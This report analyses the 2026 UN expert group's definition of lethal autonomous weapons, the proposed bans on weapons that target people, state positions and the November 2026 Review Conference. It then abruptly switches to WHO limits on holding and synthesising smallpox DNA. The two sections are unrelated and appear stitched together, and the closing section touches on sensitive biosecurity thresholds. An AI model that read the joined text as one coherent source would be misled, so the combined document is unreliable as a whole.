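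The reference to loss of life was the most disputed. Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel wanted lethality in the opening sentence. Russia's reason was that the group's mandate concerns lethal weapons. Panama asked whether the definition would then exclude a weapon that caused a civilian to lose a limb. The chair suggested "with lethal force", Brazil preferred "physical force", and Switzerland proposed just "force". The adopted phrase seems narrower than any of these, because nobody can know whether an attack will result in a death until it is over.

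The chair addressed that problem on 4 September, in a list of understandings he read out a few hours before the group adopted its report. According to the United Nations transcript, also machine-made, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement. The paragraph therefore still covers a weapon that can kill when it is used in an attack that destroys only an empty truck. Sub-paragraph (b) has the same effect.

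The fourth condition concerns the person operating the weapon, so programming done by an engineer months earlier makes no difference. On a literal reading, a stop button makes no difference either, because the weapon can still attack if nobody presses it. Sub-paragraph (c) allows governments to revise the whole description later.

### What the weapon can do

The chair also recorded that a weapon's design purpose and primary function are irrelevant, and that the group had considered proposals based on them but adopted none. The CCW's laser protocol, by contrast, depends on design purpose.

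Israel defended defining weapons by their design, arguing that the design reflects how the maker expects people to use the weapon. China feared that a capability test could class a device built to light up a battlefield or mark targets as a lethal weapon, because it might hit and kill somebody in extreme circumstances. The chair replied with the example of the German 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which soldiers found to be an excellent weapon against tanks. Norway added that design intent is hard to prove, and that engineers build most weapons to produce a physical effect rather than specifically to kill people.

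The chair and Norway have the stronger case, since a government could describe almost any armed drone as a machine for destroying equipment. But "capable" is also ambiguous when a weapon's abilities depend on what its owner installs. A drone may have a good enough camera and processor to hunt for targets by itself but no targeting program, or the program may be there in a locked file. The chair's understandings leave unclear whether either drone is already capable. A treaty could resolve this by counting every function that the user can turn on without the manufacturer's help, but that would exclude programs the manufacturer could send later.

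### Eight tanks, or any tank

Suppose an officer watching live video sees eight tanks parked beside a road and launches eight munitions at them. Another officer orders the same munitions to attack any tank they find in a valley 20 kilometres long. Under sub-paragraph (a), only the second attack falls within paragraph 25. The first officer has determined a "specific group of targets", while the second has determined only a set of potential targets and left the machines to choose among them.

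The difference was much less clear in the draft of 31 August. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned that readers might take "group of targets" to mean a whole category, such as tanks in general. It proposed "group of specific targets" instead, and Brazil, Switzerland, Norway and Austria agreed. Pakistan pointed out that armies usually define a group of targets by its characteristics. If doing so were enough to qualify for the exclusion, the rule would have no effect, and a munition that searched a wide area for one kind of object would not be covered.

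The chair kept his word order, arguing that the alternative made the word "group" redundant. But on 4 September he recorded an understanding close to what the critics wanted. Under it, a specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, and not a class within which the system determines its own targets. The distinction is workable, but it would be safer in the text of a treaty than in an oral explanation, because lawyers normally treat a negotiating record as a secondary aid to interpretation.

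It also leaves out time. The eight tanks may drive off before the munitions arrive, and an ambulance may park where they stood. Brazil was concerned about munitions that search for a chosen target for hours or even days while the surroundings change. It wanted the exclusion to apply only if people also determined the time and circumstances of the engagement. The chair added "and the moment of engagement" to that afternoon's draft. According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore answered that nobody who launches a missile or torpedo knows exactly when it will strike. Britain preferred "circumstances", and the United States suggested "the timing of the attack".

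Türkiye opposed the addition of timing because, if people must determine both the target and the moment, any weapon that selects its own moment counts as autonomous, even when a person has chosen its target. Pakistan called the addition the most important improvement in the text. The understandings of 4 September don't mention timing.

India and Singapore thought that time limits belonged in the rules on how armies may use these weapons, where other paragraphs already dealt with duration and area. That is probably the better place, because a commander can shorten a search from six hours to ten minutes without changing the weapon, and it would be odd if the weapon then stopped counting as autonomous. But those rules would not apply to weapons that the definition excludes, so the exclusion must stay narrow.

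### Six weapons under paragraph 25

A warship's close-in defence system has a radar and a fast-firing gun. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it detects an approaching missile, classes it as a threat and shoots, all within seconds. The crew has approved a kind of target but no particular missile. If the gun could also kill the pilot of an aircraft that it mistook for a missile, the system meets all four conditions. Czechia did not want a definition to cover such defences automatically, whereas Norway saw no harm in covering them, since they raise few worries about human control. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, lists reasons why older systems like this cause less concern. For example, the operators are beside the weapon and can switch it off, and they can predict what will trigger it because its target profile, a projectile in the sky, is simple.

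An anti-radar loitering munition meets the definition if its crew loads only a radio signature, because the signature describes a class of radars and the munition selects which one to strike. People often work at radars, so the strike can kill. The munition does not meet the definition if the crew chooses one known radar and the munition can home only on that radar, even if it circles for hours first. Two munitions that look the same from the ground could therefore be classified differently.

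The third case is a drone that finishes an attack for its operator. The operator marks an armoured vehicle on the screen, and the drone keeps following that vehicle after jamming cuts the video link. This drone is outside the definition because a person chose the specific target, and Israel's delegate thought everyone agreed on this point. The answer becomes doubtful if the software can look for a different vehicle after losing the first, because the opening sentence of paragraph 25 depends on what a weapon can do, while the exclusion in sub-paragraph (a) depends on what people did before a particular attack. The sensible reading is that a drone with both functions counts as autonomous whenever its search function is on.

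A drone that searches an area for any vehicle of a certain class is the easiest of the six cases to classify. It falls within the definition even if an officer chose the class, the area and the flight time. Pakistan's delegate called a munition of this sort the "paradigm case".

Anti-vehicle mines are much harder to classify. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists them among weapons with autonomous functions because they work by themselves after activation. Nobody chooses which truck sets one off, but it is debatable whether a pressure plate "identifies" anything when it reacts to weight. Chile's delegate stressed that the paragraph is not limited to artificial intelligence, which favours including mines, while China's argued that the discussion should leave out old weapons that international law already regulates. A mine that recognises the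 sound of a tank and ignores cars fits the wording much better than one with a plain pressure plate. Negotiators could avoid the question by stating that the CCW's existing mine protocol continues to govern both kinds.

Software that only recommends targets falls outside the definition, as long as a person decides whether to attack and another system fires. Australia's delegate did not think the text was meant to capture such tools. If an engineer connects the recommendations directly to a launcher, the software falls inside the definition, because it becomes one of the components operating together. If an officer must still approve each strike, the software and launcher together probably stay outside, even if the officer approves every suggestion within two seconds. The rules on human control would need to address whether that approval involves any real judgement.

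### Rival definitions

Since 2021 the ICRC has described an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. This definition has two steps instead of three and doesn't require that the weapon be able to kill. It covers simple mines as well as guns that shoot down missiles, so a treaty that banned everything it covers would ban far too much. The ICRC (2026) instead asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. It also wants to ban unpredictable ones and restrict the rest, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026). The broad definition is therefore mainly a way to decide which weapons need some rule.

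The United States defines autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, an internal policy of its defence department. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition to the department's 2012 wording. The version of 25 January 2023 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It dropped the word "human" before "operator", but Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, notes that the directive defines an operator as a person.

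The directive expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a ship's automatic defences count as autonomous. It classes weapons as semi-autonomous if they engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, which is very close to the exclusion in paragraph 25. It exempts mines. The directive requires senior review of many autonomous weapons but does not ban them, so its broad definition places few limits on the American armed forces. They might resist the same definition in a treaty that used it to prohibit weapons.

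China's proposal is the narrowest. On 31 August its delegate asked to limit the paragraph to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". A drone that hunts tanks would probably escape, because its maker could say it was built to destroy vehicles and the deaths of the crews were incidental. An earlier Chinese position paper, from April 2018, listed features that included being impossible to stop once started and being able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want a weapon like that, so a ban on it would deprive armies of very little.

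The likely results for the six cases are as follows.

| Weapon | 2026 elements | ICRC | US directive | China's August proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in missile defence | Inside if it can kill | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Anti-radar loitering munition, given only a signature | Inside | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Drone finishing an attack on a chosen target | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
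| Drone searching for a class of vehicle | Inside | Inside | Inside | Probably outside |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Disputed | Inside | Exempt | Outside |
| Software that only recommends targets | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |

A different approach would add a physical threshold that inspectors could measure. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 set one when it banned explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. A modern version might forbid autonomous weapons lighter than five kilograms, or those with a charge too small to damage a vehicle. The aim would be to ban cheap drones that could hunt people in large numbers.

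A weapon's weight does not show whether it is autonomous, however, so the treaty would still need a test of what the software does. A weight threshold would also allow a large autonomous bomber while banning a small interceptor that hits only other drones. A manufacturer could add ballast to a 4.8-kilogram drone to bring it over the threshold and avoid the ban. A threshold might still help determine which autonomous weapons to ban outright, once a functional test has established which weapons are autonomous.

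### Consensus without agreement

Sari calls paragraph 25 a mixed success because governments accepted its wording without settling what it covers. The chair had assured delegates that "operate together" meant much the same as "functionally integrated". In the post on EJIL: Talk!, Sari doubts this. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery that can fire without it. The station was not part of the weapon under "functionally integrated", since the battery didn't need it, but it might be under "operate together", because the two do operate together.

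The problem is worse in a network where any of several sensors may find the target and any of several launchers may fire. The weapon is then a different set of machines from one attack to the next, and nobody can list its parts in advance. Taken literally, the word "capable" could cover equipment that has never contributed to an attack but might. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, obliges the treaty's parties to review whether new weapons are lawful. Sari notes that they might have to extend those reviews to sensors and computers that are not weapons. It is unclear whether the governments intended this.

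The negotiating record supports the criticism. Pakistan accepted "operate together" on the understanding that it covered parts spread over separate units, while India wanted an extra word to tie the components more closely to the weapon. Both then joined the consensus. Just before the group adopted the report, Türkiye said that it regarded paragraph 25 as purely descriptive and opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument. When a CCW meeting discussed the report the following week, Austria called for negotiations on a binding instrument based on the agreed elements, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. Austria also complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the elements at the last minute. Paragraph 25 was still open on 3 September, when the chair asked delegates to leave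 it alone because he was still thinking about it, according to the United Nations transcript for that day.

Several delegates defended the vagueness. Pakistan's delegate argued that no CCW agreement had begun with a perfect description of its subject, and Ireland's thought it futile to look for a watertight definition before negotiations had started. Norway's delegate found the relation between the two sentences of sub-paragraph (a) unclear but accepted it as "constructive ambiguity", and also warned that negotiators can narrow a broad definition later much more easily than they can widen a narrow one. Ambiguity is reasonable in a non-binding document, but a binding ban would need firmer wording. A manufacturer must know before building a weapon whether it is legal, and a court could hardly convict a commander under a phrase that governments had agreed to read in different ways.

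## Which autonomous weapons would be banned, and who objects?

Governments that want new rules mostly favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict how armies use the rest. Such a treaty might ban a drone that hunts people but allow a ship's automatic gun to shoot down missiles if the crew limits when it fires and at what targets. At a preparatory meeting in September, France's delegate said the 2026 elements confirm this structure, while Cuba's delegate complained that they do not reflect it, according to the United Nations transcript. Both have a point, because the elements include some bans, but these prohibitions cover little that was previously lawful.

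### What the 2026 elements forbid and require

Human Rights Watch summarises the prohibitions as restricting systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). No army may lawfully use such a system today. IHL already forbids indiscriminate weapons, meaning those that an attacker cannot aim at a specific military target or whose effects the attacker cannot limit. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July 2026 draft spelled this out by prohibiting the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Brazil's delegate said in September that the adopted text had diluted the prohibitions and failed to recognise this one.

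Under the second tier, the elements call for people to exercise "control and human judgement" so that any use of an autonomous weapon complies with the law. According to the United Nations transcript of the drafting debate, Britain's delegate defined judgement as a person's legal assessment of what an attack is likely to do and what military advantage it will bring, and control as the measures that put that assessment into effect. Canada added that control can be direct or indirect, and that people can exercise it before or during an attack.

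The measures include limits on the types of target, how long the weapon operates and the area it covers, but the ICRC pointed out during the debate that the text sets no maximum area or time. The expert group had already agreed on similar limits and on training for operators in 2023, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) records.

Suppose an officer sends a munition to search a valley for tanks, and its software mistakes one farm lorry in a hundred for a tank. If three lorries an hour pass through the valley, a six-hour search exposes 18 of them to the munition, and the expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.18. A ten-minute search exposes half a lorry on average, which lowers the expected number to 0.005, a 36-fold reduction with the same software.

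Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC also wanted to restore an earlier draft's reference to the number of attacks. Some delegations considered this redundant because the text already referred to the scale of an operation. But a cap on attacks protects against a different danger, repeated errors. Software that misreads one lorry in a certain light will probably misread the next one too, and a swarm running the same program could repeat the mistake many times before anyone noticed.

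Delegates also disagreed about whether someone must be able to deactivate the weapon after launch. One proposal would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Singapore's delegate objected that this implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. The ICRC asked for less. It holds that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself. A timer that disarms a munition after ten minutes would provide some of that control without a radio link or quick human reactions.

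The legal force of these measures is unclear. The ICRC insisted that all of them are required, although their details vary from one attack to another. Canada denied that they are existing obligations or that they must all be applied together. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" could make essential safeguards optional. According to the United Nations transcript for 4 September, Türkiye stated for the record that every "must" in the text only reflects duties that a state already has, and that the references to control and human judgement create no new standard.

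| Rule | In the 2026 elements? | Already law? |
|---|---|---|
| No use of weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Yes | Yes |
| Enough control and human judgement to comply with IHL | Yes | The ICRC derives it from existing rules; Türkiye accepts no standard beyond them |
| Limits on target types, time and area | Yes, without figures | Only where a particular attack would otherwise be unlawful |
| Legal review of new weapons | Yes | For parties to Additional Protocol I, which Türkiye has not joined |
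| No autonomous weapons that target people | No | No |
| Attacks only on objects that are military by nature | No | No |

### The two bans that campaigners want

The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, has very similar demands. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

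The ban on unpredictable weapons overlaps heavily with existing law, since a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot judge whether civilian harm will be excessive. The ban would still be useful because each army now decides for itself how much uncertainty is too much, and a treaty could require testing in realistic conditions before use. But a weapon's predictability also depends on its surroundings. A weapon that reliably finds warships on the open sea may be unpredictable in a harbour full of ferries.

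The ban on targeting people would be new law. The ICRC's working paper proposes to forbid developing and using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase taken almost word for word from the landmine treaty. The ban would also cover any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents" a person, such as one that recognises human shapes in a heat image. A weapon that targets tanks would remain legal even though it kills their crews, because its profile describes a vehicle. A weapon that homes in on a type of field radio is harder to classify, since soldiers may carry the radio or mount it in a truck.

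The ICRC gives three reasons. First, it struggles to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a serious risk of unlawful killing, because the people in front of the sensor may be civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Second, police forces might also adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort. Third, armed groups or criminals might acquire or modify them. The proposed wording does not fully address the third reason. It forbids development and use but does not mention production, storage or sale, so a state could buy such weapons abroad and store them.

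### The civilian bus

Under international humanitarian law, an object may be attacked if its nature, location, intended purpose or current use makes it a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars.

Its example is a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry soldiers. While the soldiers are on board, the bus is a military objective by use, and an attacker may strike it if the other rules allow. An hour later, the bus is carrying ordinary passengers again. It looks the same to a camera, so a weapon programmed earlier with its description might still destroy it. A tank does not return to civilian use, so the risk is much lower if the weapon attacks only tanks.

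The limit would seriously constrain armies. Soldiers often travel in civilian pick-up trucks, and autonomous weapons could not attack those vehicles unless a person chose each one. The limit might also hamper defence, since a commercial quadcopter carrying a grenade is arguably a military object only because of how it is used. Negotiators could solve that with an exception for objects already being used to attack. Earlier versions of the rolling text included the limit, but the July draft did not, and the ICRC asked the group to restore it.

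### What the drafters took out

The heaviest cuts came in the final session, which began on 31 August. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing, among other things. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but did not block the text.

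Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. Among the further changes it lists, the final version omits references to design and development and to ethical considerations. It also omits the requirements of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability allows investigators to reconstruct how an attack happened, so a duty to hold commanders responsible is harder to enforce without it.

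Human Rights Watch's further claim that the scope shrank from all international law to IHL alone is slightly too strong. The chair and Brazil both described the adopted standard as international law applicable in armed conflict, a phrase that Britain considered wide enough to cover all relevant duties. The change still matters for police use, which the ICRC wanted the rules to address.

States also disagreed over changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel had objected to the original wording because readers might take it to mean continuous human control of the weapon, and it supported the change. Britain did too. Canada preferred the original order but accepted the change on condition that the text kept people's role in deciding how much control is necessary.

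The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина's *Россия не сняла возражений* says that the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours proposing amendments and removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. If so, this was probably the most important cut, because the check would have limited autonomy directly, while the surviving measures mostly limit the conditions in which a weapon operates.

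### Would a ban make war less cruel?

The moral case for a ban concerns the people killed. In Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026), Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, calls it a moral red line to let an algorithm make life-and-death decisions, and says that better technology cannot fix the problem. When artillery kills, a person has chosen where to aim and could have decided not to fire. This distinguishes it from an autonomous weapon, even if, as a sceptic can point out, artillery crews also kill people they never see and dying from a shell is no more dignified. The argument is a good reason to forbid machines that select people, but not a gun that selects incoming missiles.

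Accountability is a more practical concern. Hinds stresses that the commander remains responsible under existing law and nobody can hold a machine accountable. Opponents of a treaty can use the same point to argue that existing law is enough. But if a commander uses an approved weapon in an approved way and it still kills a family in a car, there may be no one to convict. Courts generally need proof of intent or at least recklessness to convict someone of a war crime, and a commander who was told that the weapon was reliable may have shown neither. Duties to test the weapon, limit where it can operate and keep records would give prosecutors something more definite to examine.

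The two sides contradict each other most plainly about error. Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages that could reduce harm under IHL. The United States pointed to benefits such as precision as early as 2021, according to Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*. They may be right in some cases, because software does not panic or fire in revenge. However, a munition accurate to within a metre can still hit the wrong bus if the system chose the wrong target. These gains are also much more plausible for warships and radars than for people, whose status can depend on whether they are raising their hands.

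Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Alabama Public Radio that individuals, armed groups and criminals can easily buy or build some autonomous weapons. A treaty between states would not bind criminal gangs, but it could reduce the number of finished weapons available to buy or steal if it covered production and transfer. A ban on use alone would do very little to limit the weapons' spread.

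### The military objections

Russia's delegate saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how its people control these weapons. Others who oppose a treaty also argue that existing international humanitarian law is enough. Austria replied that leaving the matter to national interpretation would produce a "myriad" of approaches and undermine the law. The disagreement over whether the control measures are compulsory is good evidence for Austria's view, since governments had just agreed on the wording and still disagreed about whether it was binding.

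Armies also want autonomy because jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. This need is serious, but it doesn't justify every function they want. A drone that keeps following a vehicle its operator has already chosen falls outside the definition in paragraph 25, so rules based on that definition would not restrict it. The harder case is a drone that loses its link before anyone has chosen a target. Under a ban on targeting people, it could still search for tanks but not for infantry.

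Singapore's air-defence example is easier to accommodate. Even the ICRC's full proposal would allow an automatic defence against missiles, because missiles are military by nature and the system does not target people.

The hardest objection to answer is that rivals will cheat or refuse to join. Singapore's delegate argued in September that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed outside. A country facing invasion might lose lives and territory if it gave up drones that can find soldiers under heavy jamming while the invader kept using them. Supporters of a ban can reply that states already follow rules their enemies break, including the ban on attacking civilians. But those rules rarely require an army to give up a weapon it thinks will decide battles. A narrow ban is easier to defend against this objection than a broad one, because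 an army that gives up autonomous attacks on people can still use autonomous weapons against vehicles, aircraft and missiles.

### What has happened on the battlefield

According to Haber24, a United Nations panel reported in March 2021 that the first attack by an autonomous drone may have taken place in Libya. This is hard to confirm because the wreck of a drone does not show whether a pilot was flying it.

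Stop Killer Robots says armies have tested or deployed autonomous weapons in several places, including the war in Ukraine, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robot talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. Campaigners have also accused Russia of using them in Ukraine and suggested that it obstructed the UN talks to avoid criticism, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Neither report specifies how much a person did in any particular strike. РБК-Украина describes Ukrainian operators who increasingly assign tasks to a group of machines instead of flying each one. Manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, but expect people to keep deciding whether to strike.

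Other figures cited in this debate are not evidence of autonomous attacks. According to the United Nations, drones caused 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, but Alabama Public Radio, which cites the figure, describes the drones as semi-autonomous and remotely controlled by humans. Israel and the United States used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian. Paragraph 25 excludes systems that only recommend targets, but the number of strikes raises doubts about how carefully people considered each one.

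Autonomous defences against missiles have existed for decades, and armed forces are clearly adding autonomy to drones. Autonomous attacks on people may well have happened, but the public evidence does not show how often. Anews notes that public information often does not establish how far people were involved in individual attacks. Opponents of a treaty can therefore say that the danger is speculative, while supporters can say that the world will learn of it only after such attacks have become routine.

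### Five days in Geneva

At the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference in December 2021, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were chiefly responsible for preventing treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The conference told the expert group to consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures. The group was later given the narrower task of writing elements of an instrument, which it completed in September 2026.

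In its 2025 resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the UN General Assembly asked CCW members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5 for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, The Straits Times reports.

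When the Review Conference opened on 16 November, Russia objected to letting observers, such as the European Union and campaign groups, join the debate. The conference could not adopt its agenda that day, and delegates met informally behind closed doors for much of the week. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a rule book, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). They wanted to finish the negotiations within a year, while the United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines. France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding rules, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

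By Friday night, a draft seen by the news agency AFP would have launched negotiations on a framework protocol that essentially codified the international humanitarian law already applying to autonomous weapons and could have added further rules "where appropriate". One diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, was less willing to blame only Russia and said that "nobody's innocent".

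The remaining dispute was over which verb to use. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". Other reports give the agreed word as "elaborate". The weaker word lets governments discuss an agreement without signalling that they intend to conclude one, as "negotiate" would have. Delegates announced the compromise at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

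The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, and a binding protocol remains one of the options, according to Anews. The new mandate goes further than the 2021 one because the group must now produce an instrument, not just possible measures. But it must do so by consensus, so any member can still block a binding text in 2028. Thoni said the discussions would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can only regulate. If the group takes that literally, the ban on targeting people will be hard to include, since it goes beyond IHL.

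### Where governments stand

Russia and the United States both oppose a binding treaty. Antena 3 reports that diplomats told The Guardian Russia had deliberately obstructed the November talks, while the American delegation looked for a statement that everyone could accept. In September the United States had praised the expert group's progress on defining the weapons and on the human role. It wanted to spend several more years explaining how existing international humanitarian law applies, with governments voluntarily sharing information about their own practice. Russia wanted the group to continue as a forum for discussion.

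Israel voted against the October resolution. In the drafting debate, its delegate argued that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it, without supervising it throughout. Türkiye does not want the group's work to lead to a binding instrument. It also reserved its freedom to develop weapons and said that the elements should not require states to share source code or training data.

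India asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology. Its delegate said that states "inhabit different security realities", implying that a country with armed rivals on its borders has more to lose. India would accept talks on how governments apply the agreed elements at home, but it opposes any parallel set of rules elsewhere.

China's position is the hardest to determine. In 2021, Human Rights Watch listed it as a supporter of new law, but only of a ban on use, which would have let it develop and stockpile the weapons. It abstained in October 2026. Antena 3 nevertheless lists China among the states that expressed support for a new protocol in November, or at least openness to one. In The Straits Times, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations, calls its approach "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Supporting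 a ban would require China to give up little if the treaty used China's own narrow definition of the weapons.

Antena 3's report also puts Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye in a group that opposed a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. This is misleading for at least France, whose delegate said in September that the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, and whose compromise in November included binding rules. Switzerland, which wants a binding instrument, was also open to combining it with political commitments.

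### Forty states, or 163?

Reports give very different numbers of states in favour of new rules, largely because they count different things.

| Number | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | December 2021 | States calling for new international law to ban and restrict the weapons, according to Human Rights Watch |
| 68 | December 2021 | States calling for a legal instrument at the United Nations, according to Haber24 |
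| 42 | September 2025 | States that jointly said they were ready to negotiate in the CCW on the basis of the rolling text |
| Over 70 | August 2026 | States ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 CCW members |
| 76 | September 2026 | States supporting a move to negotiations, including 70 CCW members |
| Over 100 | November 2026 | States that asked for new law, according to Antena 3 |
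| 163 | October 2026 | Votes for the First Committee's resolution |

The figure of 42 comes from Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025), the figure of over 70 from a Stop Killer Robots briefing (2026), and the figure of 76 from Human Rights Watch. The figure of 163 is the largest because all UN members could vote, including those outside the CCW, and because the resolution called for negotiations on rules without committing anyone to a binding treaty. The most useful number for the CCW is 70 of its 128 members, or 55 percent, which is a majority but far from the consensus the CCW requires.

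### A treaty without the great powers

Seventy members might be enough to call a conference on a new protocol to the CCW. Article 8 allows any party to propose a protocol, and a conference must follow if a majority of the parties agree. In September, Panama suggested exploring this route. It would get around a refusal to start negotiations, but opponents could still attend and insist that the conference adopt its text by consensus. Some of the 70 might also hesitate to force a meeting on Russia and the United States.

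Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in November that states can agree on a treaty within 15 months, РБК-Украина reports. Supporters would no longer need Russia or the United States to agree, so they could restore the paragraphs lost in September and include the ban on targeting people. They could also ban production and transfer, which would affect arms makers and component suppliers in every member state.

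Several governments that want progress are wary of moving the talks outside the convention. South Africa, which supports a negotiating mandate, warned that competing processes could deepen divisions. South Korea wanted all major states in the process. Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive, though its conduct in November gave the others a reason to try another forum.

A treaty without the United States, Russia, Israel, India and probably China would leave out many of the armed forces most likely to use these weapons soon. It would influence them only indirectly, through public disapproval, lost export markets and allies who refused to join certain operations. The landmine treaty had some effect this way, but big armies could give up mines more easily than they could now give up autonomy.

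An outside treaty would therefore work best if it were narrow. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still let members use autonomous defences and attack tanks with autonomous weapons, so they would give up less by joining. It would also set a clear rule before the banned weapons became common, and non-members might later accept that rule or at least find it embarrassing to break. A broad ban would attract fewer of the states that have autonomous weapons, and its other members would be renouncing weapons they had never planned to buy.

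Supporters of a treaty do not have to choose between the expert group and separate negotiations before 2028. They could draft a text outside the group while it continues its work, and some reluctant governments might become more flexible to avoid a treaty written without them. But if supporters wait until 2028, armies may already have bought the weapons and trained with them, and would then have to give up equipment they rely on.

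## Is any DNA sequence already restricted by international rules?

The strictest international limits on DNA concern variola, the virus that causes smallpox. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. WHO has authorised only two laboratories to keep the live virus: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta, and a Russian state centre called VECTOR, near Novosibirsk. Its rules also limit how much of the virus's DNA anyone else may hold or make. These rules are recommendations, and no treaty names a DNA sequence that people may not make.

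### A fifth of the smallpox genome

In May 2008 WHO combined its expert committees' earlier recommendations on the smallpox virus into one document, which WHO's *The Independent Advisory Group on Public Health Implications of Synthetic Biology Technology* (2015) reproduces. Under these recommendations, nobody, including the two centres that hold the virus, may genetically engineer it or try to build its full genome or a live virus from smaller pieces of DNA. Scientists may do research with the live virus only in the centres' maximum-containment laboratories and with WHO's permission.

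Other laboratories may hold parts of the genome, which are not infectious by themselves, to develop tests, vaccines and treatments, but none of them may have more than 20 percent of it at any one time. The whole genome is about 186,000 base pairs, or letters of double-stranded DNA, according to a report by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory bodies. The cap is therefore about 37,000 letters.

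A laboratory also needs WHO's approval to make any piece of variola DNA longer than 500 base pairs, even if it would stay far below the cap. The same applies to other DNA of that length if it encodes a variola protein, even if its sequence differs from the virus's own.

Laboratories that receive DNA from one of the centres may not pass it on without WHO's authorisation, and they must report every year on what they hold. Without these duties, WHO could not enforce the 20 percent cap, because it could not know how much DNA each laboratory had. As an exception, identified laboratories may freely share pieces of up to 500 base pairs as reference samples for diagnostic kits, as long as the pieces together stay within 20 percent of the genome.

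### Strong words, weak legal force

The document uses phrases such as "strictly forbidden", but it creates no legal duty until a country puts it into national law. In 2015, WHO's advisers thought that probably no member state had passed laws based on the rules, so there was no effective sanction for breaking them. Some advisers wanted to add sanctions.

The 2018 article *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* gives a more favourable account, reporting that many countries follow WHO's policies and that some have stricter legal limits on the size of pieces of variola DNA. Part of the difference may come from what each source counts. Canada, for example, makes it a crime to possess variola virus, but a country can do that without adopting WHO's limits on DNA. Both sources suggest that many of the scientists who would need to follow the rules have never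 heard of them.

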